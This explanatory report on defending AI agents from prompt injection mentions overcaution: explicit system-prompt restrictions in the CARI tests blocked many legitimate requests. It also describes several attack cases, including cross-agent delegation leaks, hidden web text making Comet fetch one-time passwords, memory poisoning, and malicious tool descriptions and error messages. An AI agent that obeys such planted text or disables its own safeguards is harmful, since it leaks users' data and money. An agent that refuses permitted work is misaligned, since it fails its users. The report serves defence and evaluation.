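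CaMeL seems to hinder stronger models less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on multi-step professional tasks in which one agent delegates to several others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One member of the team helped to create CaMeL, while Du and colleagues built a rival system, so the two groups have opposing interests. The team also switched off the policies in step 5, and strict policies might block further tasks. Somebody also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen.

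### Permissions that are safe only on their own

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that several agents can each run CaMeL and still be unsafe together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a third could send Slack messages and email. The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as data. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its message to the third agent, which took the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to email an outside address.

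Each agent had followed its own rules, but the boundary between instructions and data failed where one agent handed work to another. Giving agents separate channels for instructions and data fixed this, reducing the average attack success rate in the researchers' tests from 0.2% to zero.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a mathematical account of how safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Let $A$ be the set of capabilities that an agent has. A rule $(S, T)$ means that an agent with everything in $S$ can also do everything in $T$. The *closure* of $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, contains $A$ and everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. If $F$ is the set of forbidden outcomes, then $A$ is safe when

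$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing.$$

For example, suppose an assistant does a small charity's bookkeeping with three tools. It can read incoming mail ($m$), edit the list of suppliers and their bank details ($e$), and pay suppliers on the list ($p$). The forbidden outcome $f$ is that the assistant pays an attacker who isn't a supplier. The only rule is $(\{m,e,p\},\{f\})$.

With $m$ and $e$, planted text can change a supplier's bank details, but the assistant can't pay anyone. With $m$ and $p$, it can make the assistant pay a real supplier twice, but the money goes to a genuine account. With $e$ and $p$, the assistant can change details and make payments, but an outsider has no way to give it instructions. Each pair is therefore safe from this outcome, whereas

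$$\mathrm{cl}(\{m,e,p\}) = \{m,e,p,f\}.$$

An administrator would not have foreseen the theft when approving the tools one at a time, as with OpenAI's risk levels for connectors, or even in pairs.

Spera's theorem uses a smaller case, in which two harmless capabilities together make a forbidden third one possible. The companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, gives an example from a telephone company, where being able to read both billing and payment records makes a bulk export of customer accounts possible. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, and presents the contribution as a precise way to check for them in AI systems. Spera has a provisional patent on the method.

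Spera found that 42.6% of 900 runs of AI tools from two public benchmarks included at least one step that depended on several capabilities at once. Those steps weren't necessarily dangerous, but agents seem to combine capabilities routinely.

If $A \subseteq B$, then $\mathrm{cl}(A) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}(B)$, so removing a capability, as hardened modes do, can never make a safe set unsafe. Adding a capability can, so an administrator who restores a single connector to a hardened mode should check the whole set again. However, the method can only find combinations that somebody has written down as rules, and nobody outside OpenAI would have listed the package store that carried email between ChatGPT accounts.

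Ordinary users create risky combinations of connections without noticing. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. Each connection helps with daily work, but together they let an attacker who can write to any one of the systems try to reach the data in all of them.

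### Grading access by risk

In ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a feature is generally either available or not. The alternative is to let an agent keep its tools but limit how it uses them in each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a login isn't enough for this, because a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which specific actions it is authorised to take there.

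RATION, a system from researchers at Perplexity and two universities, works out those limits from the user's request and records of similar tasks. Before a task starts, a language model extracts any explicit constraints from the request, such as a named recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. It also assigns the task to a category. From the records of similar tasks, the system takes a list of permitted tools and the usual number of tool calls, changes to data and *tokens* (the units of text that a model processes). By default, it sets each threshold at the 95th percentile of normal use.

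Ordinary software then checks every tool call. It blocks any call that violates an explicit constraint or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If the agent exceeds one of the usual amounts, the software holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. Cumulative limits catch attacks in which each step looks acceptable. Du and colleagues describe a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission to restart the service, but enough restarts keep the service offline.

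These results come from DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks Du and colleagues used. Of the defences tested on it, Tool Filter most resembles a hardened mode because it disables every tool that a task doesn't appear to need.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% |

For most people, RATION is clearly the better choice, since it blocks more than half of the successful attacks with almost no drawbacks. It offers much less to a high-risk user, because at a 16.5% success rate, four independent attempts would give an attacker an even chance of succeeding. RATION's softer limits also loosen over time, because each intervention raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. After three interventions, an agent that persists has more than three times its original allowance.

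Tool Filter would not satisfy a high-risk user either, since an attacker would need only six attempts. It relies on a model to choose the tools for each task, and an attacker can misuse a tool that the task needs. By contrast, a fixed rule that the assistant may never make payments keeps the attack success rate for payments at zero, however many times somebody tries. It makes sense for a high-risk user to remove the few actions that could do irreversible damage and grade access to the rest.

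Some consumer products already have simpler limits on access. According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini can operate only the apps a phone's owner has allowed, starts a task only on request and is designed to ask before it buys anything. Google also plans to show which AI assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used.

### What a confirmation prompt can catch

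Asking the user to confirm an action is the usual compromise between permitting it and forbidding it. An attentive person will notice an email to a stranger, a payment they didn't order or a request to delete a folder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider confirmation a light burden for an email assistant on a desktop computer, because a user who has just asked for a message expects to check it. Checking a message by voice is considerably harder.

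A prompt that skips messages within the same organisation would still stop theft by email, but it would let through the false request to a colleague.

Some attacks get past even a careful reader. An email can carry stolen text in invisible characters. A command that moves files may look harmless to a non-programmer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a coding agent that mentions a malicious package in its code without ever asking to download it. The programmer then installs the package when the program fails to run.

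Habit weakens the check further. A person who approves 40 routine steps each working day will approve about 10,000 in a year. If one of them is malicious, the person's experience will not have prepared them to stop at it. Meta notes that a design that satisfies the Rule of Two can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. Goel adds that approval does not protect against mistakes within an operation the user has already approved.

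A hardened mode can make confirmation prompts more effective by making them rarer. If the assistant can't delete files or make payments, the user never sees prompts about those actions and can give more attention to the few that remain. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write those prompts and show the real recipient, the full text and any attachments, because a model that has followed planted instructions may also describe its own action misleadingly.

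### Memories and settings that outlive the switch

*Memory poisoning* exploits the notes that an assistant keeps between conversations. A user might ask the assistant to summarise a document containing text that gets the assistant to save a false note that a newspaper's legal department has a new address. When the user asks weeks later for a draft to the legal department, the assistant uses the attacker's address.

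*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested each stage of such an attack. Assistants saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Once an assistant had retrieved the memory in a later conversation, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The overall success rate is lower because the assistant also has to retrieve the false memory at the right time.

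*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average success rate of 50.46% for six classes of memory attack on two agents. Agents that read and wrote memory more aggressively were easier to attack. The agents retrieved saved entries without checking where the entries came from. Existing defences against prompt injection protected them only partly.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) formalizes the problem. An agent works through a series of sessions, and $M_t$ is the state of its memory after session $t$, starting from $M_0 = \varnothing$. The attacker alters something the agent reads in only one session, $t_0$. All later user requests and tool results are clean, but $M_{t_0}$ can carry the attacker's text into session $t_0 + 1$ and beyond.

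Memory carried between sessions gets around the Rule of Two, which counts properties within a single session. An agent could read untrusted web pages in one session, then use private data and send email in the next. Neither session has all three properties, but memory carries the attacker's text into the second, where it can do damage. Developers can fix this by treating any memory from a session with untrusted input as untrusted input.

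Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT does not remove saved memories, so a false note planted earlier would remain and could distort answers. If the user then turned the mode off for a single chat, the note could presumably influence that chat too, with live browsing and connectors available. High-risk users should therefore delete their saved memories before they turn on the mode. Deleting all of them is safer than looking for suspicious ones, because a good forgery looks like an ordinary fact. However, users also lose any useful information the assistant had saved about them.

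Other changes can last just as long. Goel's examples include an altered configuration file and a hidden account that lets an attacker back in. A mail-forwarding rule may be worse for a lawyer, because it runs on the mail server. Turning on a hardened mode, or even deleting the assistant, would not stop it.

The descriptions that tell a model what each tool does are also stored text that an attacker may control. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tools whose descriptions are harmless when the user approves them but change later. A malicious tool does not need access to files or email if its description can get the model to use other tools that have that access. The paper recommends recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each description and asking the user to approve the tool again if the description changes.

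Du and colleagues' results support this advice. They tested RATION against *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. In DTap's telecom tasks, two automated attack methods succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time, mainly by exploiting tool descriptions. When the researchers restored the trusted descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

The switch for the hardened mode also needs protection from the agent. An agent that works inside the user's own browser can open any page the user can, including account settings. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but hidden text on the page made Comet fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. An agent that can do that could probably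 also find and turn off a security setting. Turning off a hardened mode should therefore require something the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key.

### Suggested settings for a high-risk user

The settings below are a starting point for people who use a general assistant for confidential work, such as the lawyer or an investigative journalist. People whose work depends on a disabled function may choose differently. The assistant should not read strangers' mail and confidential files in the same session, even though the table allows it to read both.

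| Capability | Harm it enables | Function lost if disabled | Suggested setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public web pages | False answers | Current information | Read-only, from stored copies |
| Reading incoming mail | Planted instructions from anyone who knows the address | Summaries and search | Read-only, known senders where possible |
| Reading confidential files | Exposure of sources, clients or plans | Search and analysis across files | Read-only, one folder per task |
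| Sending messages and invitations | Leaks, and false requests in the user's name | Replies and scheduling | Ask every time |
| Deleting or moving mail and files | Lost evidence and hidden warnings | Automatic filing | Off |
| Buying and paying | Theft and unwanted purchases | Booking and shopping | Off |
| Operating websites where the user is signed in | Misuse of any of those accounts | Form filling and online errands | Off |
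| Running code without network access | Wrong results | Calculations and charts | On |
| Long-term memory | False facts that affect later sessions | Personalised answers | Off, after deleting what is stored |
| Adding connectors or changing security settings | Loss of the other protections | Setup through the assistant | Off |

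## Working offline or behind an air gap

Even on its strictest settings, a cloud assistant can only work on documents that are sent to the vendor's computers. High-risk users who can't accept this can run a model elsewhere. The most isolated arrangement is an *air gap*, in which the machine has no network connection to the outside world.

### Four degrees of isolation

| Where the model runs | What this protects against | Whom the user must still trust |
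|---|---|---|
| The vendor's cloud, with restricted browsing | Outsiders who plant instructions to send data to their own servers | The vendor, and any authority that can compel it to hand over data |
| The user's laptop, connected to the internet | The AI vendor seeing or keeping the documents | The makers of the model, the app and the operating system |
| The user's computer, with no network | Theft over any network, including by malware | The same makers, and whoever carries files in and out |
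| An isolated government or company data centre | Theft over the internet | The vendor, the staff who run the centre and the colleagues who share it |

A local model can still be connected to the internet. *Private, Free, and Powerful*, a guide to local AI that covers journalists' needs, shows readers how to switch on web search for a model running on their own computer. If that model can also read confidential files, the laptop meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, and the user has given up the vendor's safeguards. Running a model locally on a connected laptop removes the need to trust an AI vendor, but it may make prompt injection more dangerous unless the user keeps web search off.

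An organisation can also isolate a data centre, which lets it use a leading closed model without sending its documents to the vendor's public cloud. Google sells a system for this called Google Distributed Cloud. Shirodkar (2025), who runs the product, announced that it would offer Gemini models and described a "fully managed" service that scales from a single server to hundreds of racks. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that the air-gapped version is generally available and lists three Singaporean government agencies among the early adopters. Google also sells a connected version, so buyers can't tell from the product's name alone whether a system has an air gap.

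Buyers also need to check what any official approval covers. According to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the US Defense Department has provisionally authorised the air-gapped product at Impact Level 6, the level for classified information up to Secret. The authorisation applies only to a list of named services.

An organisation without its own server rooms can rent space. The cloud company Cirrascale (2026) offers Gemini on Google's system in its own data centres, so the customer has to trust another company.

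Many people share an isolated data centre, so data can leak between them in a way it can't on one person's offline computer. If an assistant inside the data centre can read internal mail and write to shared folders, planted text could make it move a personnel file from one department to another without touching the internet. Check Point's attack through ChatGPT's package store worked in much the same way, between accounts on OpenAI's own network.

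### How newsrooms read files on an offline machine

SecureDrop, free software from the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation, lets sources send files to a newsroom anonymously. These files may come from strangers and contain malware, so SecureDrop developed a routine for reading them on a computer called the Secure Viewing Station. *Set Up the Secure Viewing Station* specifies that this computer never connects to the internet or a local network, and that only it has the key to decrypt submissions. *Using the Secure Viewing Station* explains how to transfer files to it.

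1. On a connected computer, the journalist downloads the file, which is still encrypted. The recommended folder disappears when the computer shuts down.
2. The journalist copies the file to an encrypted USB stick kept for this purpose.
3. The journalist starts the viewing station from its own separate USB drive, plugs in the stick and copies the file across.
4. The journalist erases the file from the stick.
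5. The journalist decrypts the file on the station and reads it. Decrypting it on the stick instead could leave a readable copy for somebody to recover later.

The connected computer and the stick hold only encrypted copies, so a thief who steals either one can't read the submission. Any malware in the file runs on a machine where it has no way to contact its maker.

SecureDrop's *Working with Documents* recommends taking material off the air-gapped computer by printing it rather than exporting the file, because paper can't carry malware to the journalist's everyday computer. Printing also removes most hidden data, though watermarks and printer codes may survive. Journalists shouldn't photograph the screen with a phone, which may upload the picture to a cloud service.

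The routine is slow and prone to mistakes. In a 2021 presentation, SecureDrop's developers put the round trip at about an hour. The project warns in its description that journalists may invent shortcuts, or may start the wrong computer from the station's USB drive and expose the drive to a network. An offline machine also can't fetch security updates. SecureDrop says that newsrooms may install them late, and that an attacker who compromises the station may find files from several sources there along with the key.

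For these reasons the developers built a replacement that runs on one connected laptop. SecureDrop Workstation uses Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into isolated compartments. Each submission opens in a temporary compartment that has no internet access and disappears when the journalist closes the file. The key is kept in another compartment, also without a network, and updates install automatically. Freedom of the Press Foundation took the system out of its pilot stage in 2024. However, an attacker who broke the isolation between compartments could send files straight to the internet. The developers evidently think this is less likely than a mistake with the USB sticks, a comparison that also matters for anyone considering a new air gap for an AI model.

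### The same routine with a local model

Suppose a reporter has 300 leaked documents and wants a model to summarise them. SecureDrop's developers ask users not to install other software on the SecureDrop laptop, so the model needs a separate machine. SecureDrop's user research found that newsrooms already sometimes use separate air-gapped Macs to turn submissions into clean PDFs.

The newsroom should set up this machine before putting any documents on it. Someone downloads the model and the software that runs it, checks the files' cryptographic fingerprints against those the publishers list, and installs everything. They then disable or remove the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware and keep the machine offline permanently.

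The user moves the documents to the offline machine on an encrypted USB stick. Converting them first to a simpler format, such as images of the pages, reduces the risk from malware. The stick could also carry data out, because it will eventually return to a connected computer. A write-once DVD avoids this if the offline machine has a drive that can only read discs.

The output is a printed summary that cites the document and page behind each claim, while the original files stay inside. The reporter or one named colleague should carry everything across the air gap, since each extra person is someone else who might take a shortcut.

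*On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) tested whether small models can do this work. The tests ran on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory and used two document collections, one of which held 292 legal filings, permits and letters about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen. The model first outlined the collection and planned five to seven searches. It then ran each search separately and wrote a report on it, with each claim keyed to the exact passage it came from. After a check for relevance, the model merged the reports into one brief. A full run took two to three hours.

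The best of the three models, Qwen 3 14B, did well on the separate reports. The cited passages supported 98% of its claims about the golf course, and every citation pointed to a real passage. But when it merged those reports, it added two severe fabrications and a citation that didn't point to a real passage. A reporter would do better to work from the separate reports than from the merged brief.

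The subject also affected how much another model, GPT-OSS 20B, invented. Hagar and colleagues scored each invented claim from 1 (minor) to 3 (critical), added up the scores for each report and averaged the totals. GPT-OSS averaged 1.5 on the golf course and 22.5 on a collection about AI's effect on the environment. Its training data probably included a lot about the second subject, and it referred to documents it had never found in its searches. Local models may therefore work better on unpublished leaks than on well-known subjects.

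These models are more than a year old, and newer ones of similar size are probably more accurate. But the test documents contained no planted instructions, so the results don't show how a model would handle a malicious file.

### What can still cross the gap

A source who wants to mislead the reporter could hide text in one of the leaked files that instructs the model to leave a certain company out of its summary. An air gap wouldn't stop the model from following that instruction. The printed references let the reporter check the claims in the summary, but they don't show what was left out. An ordinary keyword search for the important names would reveal the omission, because search software doesn't follow instructions in the text. Map-reduce, the design with a separate copy of the model for each document, would also limit the damage.

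Models differ in how easily planted text can steer them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and found it potentially more robust against such hijacking than the other downloadable Chinese models it had evaluated. That is a reason to prefer one model over another, but the preferred model's summaries still need checking.

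The reporter can also leak data unknowingly. Planted text might make the model add a link to its summary, disguised as a useful source, with a whistleblower's name encoded in the address. The link does nothing on the offline machine, but if the reporter copies the summary file to an everyday laptop, clicking the link there sends out the name. If the summary is printed instead, someone would have to type out a long, odd address, which gives them time to become suspicious. A QR code removes that protection, and SecureDrop tells journalists never to scan one from a submission with a connected device. Opening an exported document on a connected computer can also leak data if the document loads an image from the web.

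The best-known attack across an air gap relied on people carrying USB sticks. Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, whose control systems had no internet connection. It spread partly on removable drives, and a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons let it run as soon as somebody looked at a drive's contents, without opening a file. Whoever brought it into the plant may not have known they were carrying it. Stuxnet was built for sabotage, but malware that steals documents can also use USB sticks to get files out, by copying them onto a stick that its owner later plugs into a connected computer.

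The model also has to be brought in from outside. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a leading Chinese model, gives loading instructions that turn on "trust remote code", an option that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's machine. A fingerprint check can confirm that the files are the ones the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest. On an offline machine, malicious code couldn't contact anyone, but it could alter summaries or write to the next USB stick plugged in.

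Installing updates late has also become more dangerous. *Open-weight models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes an October 2026 experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish the code for security fixes before the finished update reaches users. For six Firefox releases, the model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. An offline machine updated by hand every few months gives attackers far longer to do the same with a flaw in its document viewer.

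### What an offline model costs

Anyone who wants to run a model offline needs either a vendor's isolated system or an *open-weight* model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The main practical limit is memory. A model with $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bits each needs about

$$\frac{N \times b}{8} \text{ bytes}$$

for the parameters alone. A model with 35 billion parameters at four bits each takes 17.5 GB. With room for the documents and the operating system, that fits on a good laptop. LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026), a hobbyist ranking of 116 open-weight models, put one of this size first in October and gave its minimum memory as 24 GB.

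Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 TB, nearly three times the memory of the highest-memory Mac Apple sells. The previous version, Kimi K3, is about the same size, and NVIDIA's setup guide for it specifies sixteen of the company's GB300 data-centre chips. A government department could buy that many chips, but a freelance reporter could not.

Popular AI (2026), in *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra*, recommends 64 GB of memory for serious local use on a Mac mini and considers a 256 GB desktop the first to run very large local models comfortably. Viticci (2026) tested that desktop in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review* and found that it ran local personal assistants very well.

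How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to an official whose employer forbids Chinese models. On Epoch AI's index, the lag has averaged four months since January.

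Other tests show a longer lag. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer lag is probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but can't tune it to a reporter's leaked files.

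Working offline also widens the gap on some tasks, because the model can't look anything up. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, gives an example. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions to be answered without tools, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 39.4 and the commercial model it was compared with scored 65.8.

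All of these figures are for models too large for a laptop. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, and warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer. Laptop models have improved quickly since. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, and found that the top score on a general index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. A lag of a year may matter little for summarising and searching documents, but it would matter more to someone who needs the model to untangle a complicated fraud.

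Without a network, even the best model can't follow the news, check a name against today's company register, read new mail, send a reply, change a calendar or book a flight. A user who needs to do those things has to use another, connected machine.

### A reporter with leaked files and an executive with a full inbox

The reporter's 300 documents are a fixed collection, and a three-hour wait for results is tolerable in an investigation that takes months. A leak could send a source to prison, and that harm couldn't be undone. The offline machine therefore suits this reporter, and a laptop with 24 GB of memory is enough to start with. A connected laptop with a local model would also keep the files from an AI company, but spyware could still take them all.

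The reporter still has to do research online, and the questions can reveal what the files contain. Asking a cloud assistant about a payment between two named companies reveals to its vendor that somebody knows about it. SecureDrop advises researching submissions in Tor Browser, which hides who is asking. The reporter can also look up each company separately and keep the connection between them on the offline machine.

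An air gap would make the executive's assistant almost useless, because its work is mostly answering mail that arrives over a network. It also would not keep the mail from the mail provider, which already has a copy. The executive would have to carry messages to an offline machine by USB stick several times a day, and would soon stop. A cloud assistant in a hardened mode, with read-only access to mail and a confirmation before anything is sent, suits the executive better.

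If an executive uses an AI agent to handle email, running the model on the executive's laptop would keep the mail from the AI vendor, which is useful if the vendor isn't also the mail provider. Planted instructions could still arrive in the mail, and the executive's employer would have to block the channels the agent could use to send data out. Running the model in an isolated company data centre would be no better unless the executive exchanges mail only with colleagues, because a data centre that accepts outside mail no longer has an air gap.

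The executive may still have a few documents that deserve the reporter's precautions, such as the papers for an unannounced merger. Those can go on an offline machine while the inbox stays where it is. The executive then also has to keep the merger out of the inbox by asking the lawyers and bankers not to email about it.

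## Measuring how much security a mode adds

An executive who puts a cloud assistant into a hardened mode can list the functions it has lost, but can't easily tell how much less likely a theft has become. Researchers can estimate this by counting what an attacker can reach, or by attacking the system themselves and recording how often they succeed.

### Counting what an attacker can reach

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its known bugs. This takes less work than testing the system with real attacks. The count covers the things an attacker wants or can use, the channels they can act through, and the access rights that apply. In the lawyer's case, the opponent wants the settlement file and can use the web-fetching tool. The mailbox and the internet connection are channels, and permission to search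 all of the firm's storage is an access right. Turning off web access lowers the count by removing a tool and a channel.

A count like this can rank two versions of the same system, such as a phone with a hardened mode on and off, but it doesn't give the probability of a successful attack. A plain count also gives trivial and dangerous features the same weight, so later versions of the method weight each item by the damage an attacker could do with it, relative to the effort of reaching it. Permission to search the whole file store then counts for more than permission to open one folder.

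Neither version measures what the user gives up. *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate* (Snyder, Taylor and Kanich, 2017) measured both this loss and the security gained for web browsers. It examined 74 published standards, each defining a group of functions that a web page can use, such as changing the text on the page, drawing 3D graphics or making a phone vibrate.

To estimate the risk of each standard, the researchers went through the publicly recorded security flaws in Firefox since 2010 and traced 175 of them to particular standards. They also counted lines of code and published academic attacks. To estimate the benefit, two students visited websites that used the standard for about a minute each, first in an ordinary browser and then with the standard disabled, and judged whether they could still do what they had done the first time. Working separately, the students agreed about 97%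 of the time.

A standard's risk had little to do with its usefulness. More than 60% of the standards could be disabled, one at a time, without the students noticing a difference. Fewer than 1% of popular sites needed WebGL, the standard for 3D graphics, but it accounted for 22 serious flaws. The standard that lets pages respond to clicks and mouse movements had no recorded flaws, though 34% of sites needed it.

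Snyder and colleagues then put together two bundles of restrictions and tried them on 330 sites.

| Bundle | Standards blocked | Past flaws avoided | Popular sites broken | Less popular sites broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 15 | 89 (52.0%) | 7.14% | 3.87% |
| Aggressive | 45 | 123 (71.9%) | 15.71% | 11.61% |

The 15 standards blocked by the conservative bundle account for about six past flaws each. The aggressive bundle blocks 30 more, for a total of 45 (the paper also gives 42). These additional standards account for only about one flaw each, and blocking them roughly doubles the number of popular sites that break. Most people would stop at the conservative bundle, while someone expecting a skilled attacker might accept the aggressive one.

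Exempting individual sites reduces the loss of functionality. With the aggressive bundle on, YouTube worked once the researchers restored three standards for it, and Google Maps needed only one. But the students visited sites briefly and without logging in, so their results probably understate what someone who works in one complicated web application all day would lose.

### Why feature counts mislead for agents

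Counting the web standards a mode blocks works fairly well for browsers, because blocking each one removes code that may contain an exploitable bug, but an agent can leak data without any such bug.

Counting connectors can lead a buyer to choose the wrong configuration. Suppose the lawyer's assistant has ten connectors and the firm disables all but email. The count falls by 90%, but an attacker loses very little, because the mailbox can deliver planted instructions, holds private data and can send that data out. If the firm instead keeps all ten connectors but makes them read-only and blocks live web requests, the count stays high. The assistant still has ten sources of private data and several places where a stranger can write, but stealing that data is much harder.

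Counts also leave out any feature that nobody has listed. Most people wouldn't have listed the package store or the pop-ups that researchers used against ChatGPT in 2026.

### Testing an agent with planted instructions

The alternative is to attack an agent many times and record what happens. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test of this kind. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive, as well as a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives

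$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

security cases. The collection has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Each case runs in four steps.

1. The test software fills the environment with invented data and plants the attacker's text somewhere an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email.
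2. The agent receives the user's request, for instance to count the day's appointments, and works on it with the tools provided.
3. A short program compares the environment before and after the run, reads the agent's answer and decides whether the agent did what the user asked.
4. Another program checks whether the attacker's goal came about, for example whether a security code went to the attacker's address.

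Both checks are ordinary code. A language model would be a risky judge because it would have to read the planted text, and a good enough injection might take over both the agent and the judge.

AgentDojo reports the attack success rate and two kinds of utility. *Benign utility* is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking. *Utility under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly, without harmful side effects, despite the planted text. An attack that stops the agent from working lowers utility under attack even if the attacker doesn't achieve their goal.

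An attack success rate means little without these other figures. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that halts the agent whenever it flags incoming text as an injection. With GPT-4o, the detector cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 34.67% to zero, but it also cut benign utility from 69% to 7%. A disabled agent would also have had an attack success rate of zero, with only slightly lower utility.

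An attack success rate can also be low because the agent isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, which often did only half of the task. AgentDojo therefore also gives agents the attackers' goals as ordinary requests, to test whether they can carry them out.

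An attack success rate averaged across environments can hide a user's actual risk. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. For a user who works mainly in Slack, that figure is more relevant than the average for all four environments.

In Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, a defence called Tool Filter disabled every tool that a task didn't appear to need. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only require reading while the attack requires writing. In 17% of the cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so no choice of tools could allow the task and rule out the attack.

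### What restrictions cost in recent tests

The measured loss of usefulness from a restriction varies greatly with the test. Du and colleagues ran Tool Filter with GPT-4.1 on the AgentDojo, AgentDyn and Agent Security Bench (ASB) benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed, without and with the filter | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 53.7%, 0.0% | 68.3%, 0.0% |
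| AgentDojo | 62.5%, 3.4% | 86.0%, 34.5% |
| ASB | 46.8%, 9.5% | 77.8%, 56.8% |

On AgentDyn, whose tasks involve changing plans, no attacks succeeded with the filter on, but the agent also completed no tasks. On ASB, the agent still completed almost three quarters of what it had completed without the filter. A vendor could truthfully quote either result, so users need to know which benchmark most resembles their own work.

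*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests restrictions on coding agents against an attack called Cross-Boundary Adversarial Runtime Injection. Several developers are working on the same program, and the attacker controls one part of it, such as the server that the other parts contact. When another developer's agent runs a test, the attacker's server returns an error message containing instructions, which the agent takes as advice on fixing the error. The ten versions of the attack included stealing secret keys for servers and AI models, changing file permissions and trapping the agent in endless retries. They succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials against five models without added defences.

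The researchers then tried two additions to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One was a general warning that error messages and tool outputs might contain unsafe instructions. The other explicitly restricted actions such as reading secrets, sending data out, changing permissions and deleting files. They ran each attack 15 times under each condition. They also paired every attack with a legitimate request that arrived through the same failing test and needed the same or a closely related capability.

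| Addition to the system prompt | Model | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Explicit restrictions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Explicit restrictions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning did little for security. The explicit restrictions stopped most attacks but also blocked many legitimate requests, four in five of them with GPT-5.4-mini. Fu and colleagues chose legitimate requests that resembled attacks, so a programmer who seldom asks an agent to handle credentials or permissions would lose less of its usefulness than the 40% and 80% figures suggest.

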